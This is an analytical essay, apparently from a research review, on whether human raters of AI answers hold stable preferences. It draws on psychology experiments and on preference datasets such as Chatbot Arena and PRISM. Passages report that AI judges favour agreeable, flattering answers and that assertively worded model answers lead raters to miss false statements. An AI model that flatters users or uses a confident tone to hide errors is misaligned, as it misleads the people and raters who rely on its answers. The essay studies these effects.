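Raters don't usually price model answers, but they sometimes score them separately instead of comparing them. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found that people favored the option that was better on the main quality most often when they chose or judged how strongly they preferred one option, less often when they rated options, and least often when they matched or priced them. If Ruth and Omar both regard accuracy as the main quality, the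 short leap-year answer should do better in comparisons than in separate scores.

Another effect could work the other way, because some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them with. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People rated the first more favorably when they judged the candidates separately, but preferred the second when they judged them side by side, apparently because they could then see how large the difference in jobs was. A rater may likewise have little idea whether 400 words is long until a 100-word answer appears next to it. A comparison could then favor length instead of accuracy, so the theory predicts that a change of format will matter, but not always in which direction.

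Psychologists also disagree about what changes with the task. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that changing weights did not fit their data, and proposed that people instead change how they combine the information. They agree that the order of preference depends on the form of the question. But changing the other bets in the experiment altered the ratings and prices with little effect on the order, so people's rankings don't shift with every change of context.

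### Values that start from an arbitrary number

Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic sides with the third on decisions that are important, complex or unfamiliar, arguing that people form their preferences as they decide. They may ignore whatever the options have in common, choose by the most important quality, or think of extra considerations that favor one option. These methods are sensible, but the same person can decide differently when the question is asked another way.

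The reversals could still come from people who hold a rough value in mind and report it badly. Ariely and colleagues tested whether such a value exists. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet over 95 percent of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

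In the researchers' account, a person has only a range of acceptable prices for an item. If a student would consider anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine, her range doesn't settle whether to pay $25. Whatever she decides becomes a precedent. If she agrees to $25, she must then value a finer bottle above that. Her prices look orderly because they all follow from one arbitrary decision.

Later attempts to repeat the result suggest that the effect is weaker. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who found very weak effects on the prices of goods and none on the prices of lotteries. A meta-analysis of 53 studies by Maniadis and colleagues found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. The effect was larger when the starting number wasn't random, in which case people may have had some reason to treat it as information.

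Even if the keyboard result held at full strength, it would cast more doubt on scores than on comparisons. A rater's idea of what deserves four out of five could depend on the first few answers she sees, but she could still reliably prefer a better answer to a worse one of the same kind. The leap-year answers are harder to rank because each is better in a different way.

### Survey answers without an opinion behind them

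In political science, Converse (1964) reached a related conclusion in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, using interviews that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews. On a question about electric power and housing, he could account for the changes almost perfectly by assuming that one group had firm opinions and the other answered at random. The random answers are called non-attitudes.

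Suppose 20 percent of people have firm opinions and 80 percent toss a coin at each interview. The people with firm opinions and half of the coin tossers, 60 percent in all, will give the same answer in the first two interviews. A third of this group has firm opinions, so 67 percent of the group will give the same answer a third time. People who changed sides between the first two interviews are all coin tossers, and only half of them will repeat their second answer.

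A population without coin tossers would give the same figures if everyone had a favorite side and named it 72 percent of the time. Sixty percent would be consistent over two interviews, 67 percent of those would be consistent over three, and people who changed sides between the first two would divide evenly in the third. Converse's pattern is good evidence that the changes were momentary and not lasting conversions, but people with weak opinions could have produced it too. A fourth interview would help separate the two populations, since 30 percent of people would give each answer twice in the one with coin tossers and 24 percent in the one without.

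In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) rejected the assumption that people either have an opinion on a survey question or don't. They argued that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues, and answer from whichever ideas come to mind most readily. For Omar, these might include the pleasure of learning about Julius Caesar and the embarrassment of once repeating a wrong date. Suppose 70 percent of the thoughts that could occur to him favor the long answer. If he goes by the first one, he picks the long answer 70 percent of the time and, if asked twice, makes the same choice 58 percent of the time. If he waits for three thoughts and follows the majority, these figures rise to 78 and 66 percent.

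Omar constructs his judgments in this example, but they still carry information, because the mix of thoughts behind them is his own and may last for years. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the same is true of a rater who picks the same answer in 75 percent of contexts, and they consider training on such a weak preference defensible. They make an exception when the choice varies with surface wording or the order of the answers, because a model shouldn't learn from those effects.

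If people answer from whatever comes to mind, wording that brings up particular considerations should change their answers. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (1990), Zaller found such shifts in two of the four issue areas he tested. Including the considerations in the question made people's answers only slightly more stable. These results partly support the theory. In *Belief systems today* (2006), Kinder thinks that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much study as non-attitudes.

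### Discovering a preference or settling into one

Plott, who in 1979 had failed to make reversals disappear, later argued that people have stable preferences and discover them through practice. In *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he distinguished people's first, impulsive responses to an unfamiliar task from the more systematic choices they make once they have experience, feedback and a reason to care. On this view, when experimenters ask each question only once, people answer before they have worked out what they want.

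Some later experiments support him. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) finally eliminated reversals in markets where people repeated their decisions, saw the results, and paid heavily for inconsistency.

But people who become consistent haven't necessarily discovered what they want. They may have settled on one of several possible answers and kept to it, as the theory of arbitrary starting points predicts. Researchers can test this by giving people different starting points. Practice should bring their answers together if they are discovering what they want, and leave them apart if they are sticking to a precedent. Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant noise to 132 students and recruiters, and asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50. Then, in each of nine rounds, they asked everyone how much they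 would want to be paid to hear it. People who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The researchers report that the difference didn't shrink with experience. But nine rounds with a noise is much less practice than years of reading and writing, so the result doesn't rule out discovery over a longer period.

Itamar Simonson argued in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) that people also have inherent preferences, which exist before they meet an option and which they may not know about. A shopper learns little from the word "medium", so the display might sway her, but after sleeping on the pillow for a week she will know whether it suits her, and the display will no longer matter. Experiments that only describe the options to people may miss such preferences. However, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report cases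 in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* in which people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it.

Both replies may be true of people and still offer little reassurance about raters. Omar reads the two answers, picks one and goes on to the next pair, without ever having to use the leap-year answer. If he gave a talk based on it and someone corrected the date, he might discover how much he minds errors. Any feedback he gets as a rater is likely to be about whether he followed the instructions or agreed with other raters. Practice with such feedback could make him more consistent by teaching him what the developer wants, whatever he would have wanted himself.

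### A rater who weighs accuracy against length

Suppose a rater compares a long answer with a short one on accuracy and length alone. Let *A* be the long answer's advantage in accuracy, which is negative if it contains more errors, and let *L* be the advantage it gains from its length. The rater gives accuracy a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and picks the long answer if

*wA* + (1 − *w*)*L* > 0.

In the constructed version of this model, *w* depends on what stands out to the rater at that moment. It falls when Omar notices a heading and rises if he has just corrected a date in another answer.

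When the longer answer is also more accurate, both terms are positive, so every rater picks it regardless of her weight. The two cues conflict in the leap-year pair. If the error and the extra history are equally large, with *A* at −1 and *L* at 1, a rater picks the long answer when *w* is below one half. If the extra history counts for three times as much as the error, she picks it when *w* is below three quarters.

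Suppose the cues point the same way on 46 percent of pairs and conflict on the other 54 percent, where raters split evenly because they notice different things. Overall agreement is then 46 + 27 = 73 percent, the same as if raters agreed on the clear pairs and flipped coins on the rest.

These raters aren't choosing at random, however, and their preferences can be strong. With *A* at −1 and *L* at 1, a rater with a weight of 0.4 prefers the long answer by 0.2, and a rater with a weight of 0.6 prefers the short one by 0.2. If both the error and the extra history are ten times as important, those margins grow to 2, but each rater still picks the same answer. Larger differences between two answers can therefore strengthen raters' preferences without making the raters agree more.

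The model also covers lasting differences between raters. If Ruth's weight is always 0.6 and Omar's is always 0.4, they belong to two fixed camps. If each rater's weight is drawn afresh for every judgment, there are no camps, and repeat agreement is 73 percent, the same as agreement between raters. The layout can also shift all the raters' weights together, since they all see the same heading. The table shows how agreement changes as more raters follow length when the cues conflict.

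| Picks for the longer answer when the cues conflict | Agreement on those pairs | Agreement on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 70% | 58% | 77% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

### When construction raises agreement

In the last row, every rater judges by length alone, so they agree perfectly. But perhaps none of them has a settled view that longer answers are better. Each may have picked the longer answer because its length stood out, and a different layout might have led them all to check the dates instead.

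Forming judgments on the spot can raise agreement above what settled preferences would give. Suppose 60 percent of raters firmly put detail first and 40 percent firmly put accuracy first. They agree on 52 percent of the pairs where the two criteria conflict and 74 percent of all pairs. The developer then halves the time allowed for each comparison, so nobody can check facts and everyone picks the longer answer. Agreement rises to 100 percent, but the labels no longer reflect the priorities of the 40 percent who care most about accuracy. A developer who watched only the agreement rate would think the change had improved the data.

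Low agreement is therefore not necessary for construction. It isn't sufficient either, since firm camps or indifferent raters can also produce it.

### What each explanation predicts

The theory that people construct their judgments during the comparison is compatible with any agreement rate, so agreement rates alone can't test it. A researcher can test it by predicting in advance which cue or wording will change people's choices, and in which direction. If she looks for a cue only after seeing the results, she will nearly always find one that fits them.

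Repeating a comparison is the least decisive of the available tests. The student with the two bets chose the same one every time, even though he put a higher price on the other.

Rewording is a better test, but both versions must ask for the same judgment. If Ruth picks one answer as "better" and the other as "easier to read", she may have applied two settled standards to two different questions. Asking "Which answer is better?" one time and "Which answer is worse?" another time avoids this problem, because anyone with a settled preference should name a different answer each time.

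Altering a cue requires similar care, because adding a heading may be enough to sway a rater who is indifferent between the answers. To separate indifference from construction, a researcher would have to add the heading to answers that differ in ways the rater can see and cares about. A rater with a lasting taste for headings would also respond to the change, but she should respond the same way on other pairs and under other wordings. The table applies to pairs on which raters disagree.

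| Test | Indifference | Stable heterogeneity | Constructed judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a tie | Many ties; few opposite picks remain | Few ties; opposite picks remain | Few ties once a cue has decided the matter; more if the rater feels torn |
| Repeat the comparison later | About half of picks change | Picks stay the same | Picks stay the same if the same cues stand out, and change if others do |
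| Reword the question without changing its meaning | No consistent shift | No shift | A shift toward the quality that the wording brings to mind |
| Score answers separately instead of comparing them | Scores nearly equal; any reversals go both ways | Each rater keeps her own order | Reversals mostly in one direction |
| Alter a cue but keep the content | Can tip close pairs only | Moves only raters with a lasting taste for that feature | Moves many raters, even when the answers differ in substance |

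## Length, confidence and formatting as cues

We can't tell from Omar's choice why he preferred the long leap-year answer, because it had a heading, a list and a confident tone but also included information about Julius Caesar. Most evidence about cues has the same problem. Researchers find that raters tend to choose answers with some feature, but those answers usually differ in content too. A few researchers have run experiments in which they rewrite answers to change one feature and keep the rest as similar as possible. For some cues, the two kinds of evidence suggest opposite effects.

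### Length

Raters choose the longer answer slightly more often than the shorter one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked how often always picking the longer answer would match the label in three datasets. It matched 55.7 percent of the human choices in WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. It matched more often on technical questions labeled by readers' upvotes (59.6 percent) and on conversations with automatically generated labels (63.1 percent).

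A length preference as small as WebGPT's explains almost none of the agreement between raters. If length were all that two raters had in common, they would agree only 51 percent of the time. Length could still strongly influence raters on some pairs of answers if they favored brevity on others.

Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in length between the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. But all the answers came from one small model and were capped at roughly 100 words, which is shorter than the average WebGPT answer. The raters may therefore have seen too little variation in length for it to matter.

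The operators of Chatbot Arena have tried to separate length from quality statistically. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula that turns users' votes into ratings of models. If *d* is model A's rating minus model B's, the adjusted formula for length alone is

chance of choosing A's answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*d* + *gs*))).

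Here *s* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and *g* is how strongly length affects the votes. The researchers also rescaled *s*, which doesn't affect the idea. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra words count for more between two short answers than between two long ones. The long leap-year answer is four times the length of the short one, so *s* is 3/5. If *g* were 1 and the two models were equally good, the long answer would win 65 percent of the votes. Without the extra term, the formula would give the model that wrote the long answer a higher rating.

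The full version also adjusts for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. With this adjustment, the smaller models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had the largest effect of any style feature.

Because each model has its own rating, *g* depends on how votes change when the same models write longer or shorter answers. But a model may write more when it has more to explain, and *g* will then include the value of the explanation. For example, Li and colleagues note that an answer that sets out its reasoning may be both longer and better. They call their analysis observational and say they hope to run randomized trials.

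An experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to holding content fixed. The researchers had GPT-4o lengthen answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions, then shorten the results again. Three people from Prolific compared each lengthened answer with its re-shortened version, and could call a tie. Both versions were rewrites, so any awkwardness caused by rewriting would affect both. In the 89 pairs where a majority preferred one version, the majority chose the longer one only 33.7 percent of the time.

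This preference for brevity is weaker than it looks, since a majority vote exaggerates the raters' individual preference. If each rater picked the shorter version 61 percent of the time, a majority of three would pick it 66 percent of the time. The raters also disagreed a lot. The researchers reported 71.9 percent agreement for these pairs, counting a 3–0 vote as full agreement and a 2–1 vote as two thirds. Three raters choosing at random would score 75 percent, or slightly less if they sometimes chose a tie.

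The rewriting may also have made the prose worse. In the researchers' example, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words, and the claim that exercise strengthens muscles becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training". A rater who rejects that sentence may not dislike long answers in general. The experiment therefore shows that people don't automatically prefer wordier answers, but not how they would respond if the added length contained more facts.

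### Headings, lists and technical language

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that predict raters' choices without specifying those features in advance. Their program turns the difference between two answers into a list of numbers and learns to reconstruct that list from about four of 32 possible features. A language model then describes each feature in words, working from examples. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers where they could.

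Answers with headings, lists and bold text were 19 percentage points more likely to win on Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullets lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points.

Movva and colleagues point out that a feature can predict choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. After reading some of these answers, the researchers concluded that raters had probably rejected them because sustainability had little to do with the question.

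Such correlations can be misleading, as with technical language. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train reward models, treating the labels as human choices. When only one of the two answers used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. But when the researchers added jargon to plain answers in an experiment, raters preferred the technical version only 20.9 percent of the time. People who like expert answers may put up with the jargon that comes with them, but adding jargon to a plain answer makes it harder to read without adding expertise.

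Both kinds of evidence show a preference for lists and other structure. In the 2,500 comparisons, an answer with a list beat one without a list 65.5 percent of the time. In the experiment, raters chose the more structured version about nine times in ten. The researchers suggest that the preference may have been stronger in the experiment because structure was easier to notice when little else differed. However, the paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but it leaves unclear how the researchers produced the less structured answers.

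Many people would defend a preference for lists, since lists are easy to scan. Some evidence also suggests that this taste differs between raters and lasts from one conversation to the next. Movva and colleagues found that raters in Community Alignment differed more over paragraphs versus lists than over any other feature. They estimate that 18 percent prefer paragraphs, assuming that tastes follow a bell curve. Learning each rater's taste from up to 16 of her conversations improved predictions of her other choices, but only by about one point on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Knowing a rater's taste in formatting therefore resolves very little of the disagreement.

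### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, a preprint, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write in four styles, using instructions that raters could not see. One style was cautious, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic, and another was authoritative and persuasive, as if it were very knowledgeable. The other two used simple language, as if for a child, or long words and technical terms. The models also wrote answers without any of these instructions, producing 1,500 outputs in total, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

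Three separate groups of people from Prolific judged the outputs. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another looked for specific errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The third rated how assertive and complex each answer was, and their ratings confirmed that the hidden instructions had changed the tone as intended. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

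The table gives the share of answers in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals to answer.

| Hidden instruction | False statements, found by raters | False statements, found by researchers | Misrepresented prompts, found by raters | Misrepresented prompts, found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

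In cautious answers, raters reported false statements a little over half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive answers they reported them less than a tenth as often. Complex language had no such effect. Raters reported false statements in 5.1 percent of the simply worded answers, compared with 25.0 percent for the researchers, and in 4.4 percent of the complex ones, compared with 18.6 percent.

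The researchers checked only about 60 answers per version, so the rise in real errors from 12.5 to 24.6 percent could be due to chance. But raters reported less than a third as many false statements in assertive answers as in cautious ones, and nothing suggests that the assertive answers contained fewer.

The figures for raters are low partly because of how the study combined their judgments. It recorded the most common verdict on each answer, and averaged the verdicts when they tied. If each of four raters had a 20 percent chance of spotting an error, this method would record the error only about 10 percent of the time. Individual raters may therefore have caught more errors than the table shows.

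Answers rated as more assertive or more complex also tended to get higher quality scores, with correlations of 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since people may find an answer more assertive because it is good. The wording of the rating form makes this more likely. Under the heading "Persuasiveness", raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, and most people would find a good explanation more persuasive than a bad one.

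Comparing the versions avoids that problem. On average, answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher for quality than those written without an instruction, and cautious answers scored lowest. But the instructions changed more than the tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent and tended to produce shorter answers with fewer facts to get wrong. For example, one model normally gave a recipe when asked how to make sloe gin, but under the cautious instruction it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how ordinary gin is made. A rater could mark that answer down for lacking the recipe, regardless of its tone.

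Raters also let their overall impression of an answer affect their judgment of its facts. In an earlier part of the study, raters sometimes saw an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. They correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts without regard to the prompt. An assured style may likewise make false statements seem true.

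People don't seem to favor confidence everywhere. Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points in Anthropic's data, while giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points on Reddit. In PRISM, where participants often discussed topics like abortion and religion, asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8 points. PRISM participants also disliked answers that declined to take any view on controversial topics. These datasets involve different people and tasks, but a simple reflex in favor of confidence wouldn't produce this pattern.

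Whether raters prefer enthusiasm also depends on the request. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a 2025 follow-up to the style adjustment, reports that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Someone who asks for an insult and then votes for the harshest one has a clear preference.

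### Agreement with the user

An answer can also please by agreeing with the person who asked. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and rewrote the answers to be more agreeable. Raters preferred the agreeable version only about half the time, while AI judges preferred it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time.

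But the raters were reading answers to somebody else. A person who thinks modern art is lazy may enjoy hearing that she is right, but a stranger has less reason to care. Agreeing with the user may have more influence on Anthropic's raters and Chatbot Arena's users, who judge replies to their own messages. An even split could also hide strong reactions, if raters who share the user's opinion like the agreeable answer and the others dislike it. To find out, researchers would need to ask raters for their opinions beforehand, then vary whether the answer agrees with those opinions.

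### Whether a cue reflects a taste or a shortcut

If raters choose longer answers more often, they may do so for different reasons. Some may want the detail, and would still want it after careful thought. Others may treat length as evidence of quality, because a longer answer has often taken more effort. Still others may be swayed by length without a good reason to rely on it, and only this is the kind of shortcut that should worry a developer.

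A rater can sensibly use length as evidence. Suppose that by her own standards the longer answer is better on 65 percent of pairs, but the subject is technical and her reading identifies the better answer only 60 percent of the time. When she thinks the shorter answer is better, there is still a 55 percent chance that the longer one is. She therefore does best by always picking the longer answer, which makes her right 65 percent of the time.

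Now suppose she has time to look things up, and her reading becomes 80 percent accurate. When she thinks the short answer is better, she now has a 68 percent chance of being right, so she should trust her reading. She will pick the longer answer 59 percent of the time instead of always.

Giving some raters more time or a fact-check could show whether a cue reflects a settled taste. It would not distinguish a sensible use of evidence from a shortcut, because in both cases the cue should matter less once raters can judge the content directly. To separate these two, a researcher could tell raters that longer answers in the current batch are no better than shorter ones, and see whether they stop relying on length.

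| Test | Considered taste | Sensible use of evidence | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give raters more time or a fact-check | Effect stays | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks |
| Tell raters that the cue doesn't indicate quality in this batch | Effect stays | Effect disappears | Much of the effect stays |
| Add length without adding information | Effect stays only if they like length itself | Effect disappears once they see the padding | Effect stays unless they notice the padding |

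None of these studies randomly varied how much time or fact-checking raters had. The padding experiment is relevant to the last row. Its raters preferred brevity, which is evidence against both a taste for length itself and an automatic pull toward it. But the conditions encouraged careful reading. Each person could judge at most three pairs per study and had to justify every choice, and the researchers warned that they would reject careless work. Someone who judges dozens of pairs a day without having to explain her choices might rely on length much more.

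The evidence of a shortcut is better for confidence. Raters reported fewer errors as the tone became more assertive, even though they had been told to check for errors and had the means to do so. A taste for assertive writing might explain higher quality scores, but it would not explain why raters overlooked false statements. Raters may have learned that people who sound sure are usually right, which would make confidence reasonable evidence in ordinary life, but in this experiment the confidence came from a hidden instruction. The same raters might overlook a wrong date when comparing two answers, but Hosking and colleagues collected separate scores and error reports, so how often this would change the rater's choice is unknown.

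The same study comes close to testing the effect of fact-checking. The people who looked for errors also gave each answer a quality score, and their scores tracked errors more closely than the scores of the group that judged only quality. This could mean that checking makes people care more about errors. But the error reports and scores came from the same people, so someone with a low opinion of an answer might have marked it down on both.

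All five models received slightly higher average scores from the error-checkers than from the other group. Meta's Llama 2, which raters found unusually assertive for its quality, averaged 3.63 among the checkers and 3.52 among the others. If checking had stopped people from being impressed by its tone, its score should have fallen relative to the other models' scores, but it did not. This is weak evidence, because the checkers missed most of the errors.

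A better experiment could use the leap-year answer. A researcher would write a confident version and a hedged version with the same facts, then make two copies of each, one with the correct date of 1582 and one with the wrong date of 1592. Raters would compare a confident version with a hedged version that gave the same date. Some raters would have 30 seconds, some as long as they liked, and others would receive a note with the correct date.

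The pairs with the correct date would be a cleaner test of taste. When the date is wrong, a rater who reads the note might turn against the confident version because being wrong and certain is worse than being wrong and hesitant. When the date is right, the note gives her no new reason to dislike confidence, and she no longer needs the tone to judge whether the date is true. If she then stops preferring the confident version, she was probably using tone to judge accuracy. If she still prefers it, she probably likes the tone itself, and a reward model that learns to favor that tone would be learning something she wants.

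## Asking the same rater again: repeats, rewordings and changes of scale

If Omar picks the long leap-year answer today and the short one on Thursday, a lasting taste for detail can't explain both picks. But developers seldom measure repeat agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person rarely judges the same answer twice in the most widely used preference datasets. Much of the evidence on consistency comes instead from scores, or from people who judged similar but not identical material.

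### The same pairs, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study of personalized answers, includes a direct test. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT, along with notes about their interests and recent lives. An AI model answered each question twice, once with the relevant notes and once without. Participants then said which answer they would rather receive, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

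Ten of them came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Repeat agreement | Rough 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals treat the 75 comparisons as independent, but each person supplied seven or eight of them on average. If some people are much more consistent than others, the intervals should be wider. The overall figure is compatible both with raters who repeat their choices little more often than chance and with raters who change fewer than one choice in four.

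Some of the 24 changes were probably mild. A repeat counts as agreement only if the person prefers the same answer both times, so moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" lowers the rate as much as a full reversal. Ties made up 18 percent of the study's main data. If they were equally common in the second round, they would account for 13 or 14 of the changes, and only 10 or 11 would be reversals. If the people who chose a tie had been forced to pick an answer and had split evenly, repeat agreement would have been about 77 percent.

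An AI model screened 100 candidate pairs for each participant and kept the 15 whose answers differed most because of the notes, so the pairs weren't near-duplicates. But two answers can differ a great deal without either being better. Under the study's ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalized answer 39 percent of the time and the other one 42 percent. A runner might find a training plan that mentions their bad knee thoughtful one day and intrusive another. We would expect such changes if people construct their judgments on the spot, but also if they value the two answers about equally.

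Each participant judged answers to her own questions, which nobody else judged, so the repeat identity can't be applied to the 68 percent here and the usual 60 to 75 percent for agreement between raters. The identity requires both rates to come from the same pairs. If they did, equal rates would mean that people disagree with themselves as often as with each other, which would leave no room for lasting differences between them.

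A reward model's accuracy can also exceed the rate at which people repeat their own choices, because a person's earlier choice is a noisy guide to what she usually prefers. The researchers tested their models only on "much better" choices, because the repeat rate for slight preferences was low. Their reward model predicted 72.8 percent of these choices, almost exactly the rate at which people repeated them, but that rate is not necessarily the limit. If people make their usual choice 85 percent of the time on every pair, they will repeat themselves on 74 percent of pairs, and a model that always predicted their usual choice would be right 85 percent of the time. With the same repeat rate, the limit would be 74 percent only if people always made the same choice on some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

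### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing data for accidental repeats. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of scores, each pair from the same person rating closely matching material. In 136 pairs, or 20 percent, the scores differed by at least 15 points.

More than half of those 136 pairs weren't true repeats, because the answers differed in 71 of them, though the prompts were identical in all but one. A careful rater may well give different answers different scores.

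The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56 percent of her similar pairs. That figure probably comes from a much larger pool, described in an appendix, of 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, 55 percent of which differ by at least 15 points. The average difference reported for the 683 pairs, 23.7 points, also fits the larger pool better. If only a fifth of the 683 pairs differed by 15 points or more, that fifth would have to differ by almost 60 points on average. The researchers matched prompts by their wording, so the larger pool may consist mostly of different answers to the same prompt. In that case, it would be weak evidence of whether raters repeat themselves.

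For a stricter test, the researchers kept the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. One person typed "Hello" three times, received the same friendly greeting each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the 44 pairs by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
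|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral and political values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

They separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. Their example of a constructed preference was a person who gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, a reply that could seem balanced or evasive. They counted a score as a measurement artifact if it suggested confusion, such as a 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words.

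These percentages describe only inconsistent cases. The researchers had already excluded every case where a person scored the same answer about the same way twice, so a stable preference could not appear in the table. The 2 percent therefore does not estimate how many ratings are genuine. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses.

Content alone also predicts most of the researchers' categories. Someone who labeled every greeting and factual question a non-attitude and everything else a constructed preference, without looking at the scores, would match the researchers on 38 of the 44 cases. The researchers used content to assign the categories, yet they regard the close link between the two as support for their scheme. Some cases are debatable even by their own rules. They classify one person's scores of 89 and 15 for an accurate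 explanation of geocaching as a non-attitude, but their coding guide uses geocaching as an example of a subject on which someone might want more or less detail.

An identical reply can also deserve different scores in different conversations. One participant thanked the chatbot for its advice in two conversations and got the same reply both times, "You're welcome" with a line about investing, but scored it 100 in one and 50 in the other. Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM scores as overall ratings within full conversations, so both scores may be reasonable if the advice was better in the conversation where the reply scored 100.

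Even real inconsistency in scores need not affect choices, since a generous mood that raises every score equally leaves the order of preference unchanged.

### One request in two wordings

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find similar ones. Seven pairs of requests yielded 673 pairs of ratings, and in 240 of these, or 36 percent, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

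The program relied on embedding similarity, a rough guide to meaning that compares numerical summaries of two texts. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of AI answers and found a correlation of only 0.42 between embedding similarity and perceived similarity of meaning. They used a different program and longer texts, but the same problem appears in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues read the seven pairs and judged that four differed in ways that ought to matter. In one of these, one request described children tormenting a stray cat, while the other asked for days of abuse with details of the injuries.

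On those four pairs, raters scored the worse request more than 15 points higher about 106 times, as the researchers expected. The headline count of 240 inconsistencies still includes these cases.

The researchers considered the other three pairs equivalent, and on these 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of both requests | Average harm ratings | More than 30 points apart |
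|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Nearly everyone thought the Goldman Sachs questions were harmless, which left little room for ratings to differ. On the app, many people's ratings moved a long way, but in both directions, so the averages hardly differed. Only the reactor pair's ratings shifted clearly in one direction, as we would expect if certain words alarm people. One person rated one version 100 and the other 0.

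Readers could disagree about whether the two reactor requests are equivalent. One is about rapidly increasing the reaction while ignoring alarms, and the other is about maximizing power output while suppressing shutdowns. A reader might take the first for sabotage and the second for reckless management. In the app pair, one person promises not to exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. The researchers treated a similar statement of good intentions as a real difference when they compared two requests about self-injury.

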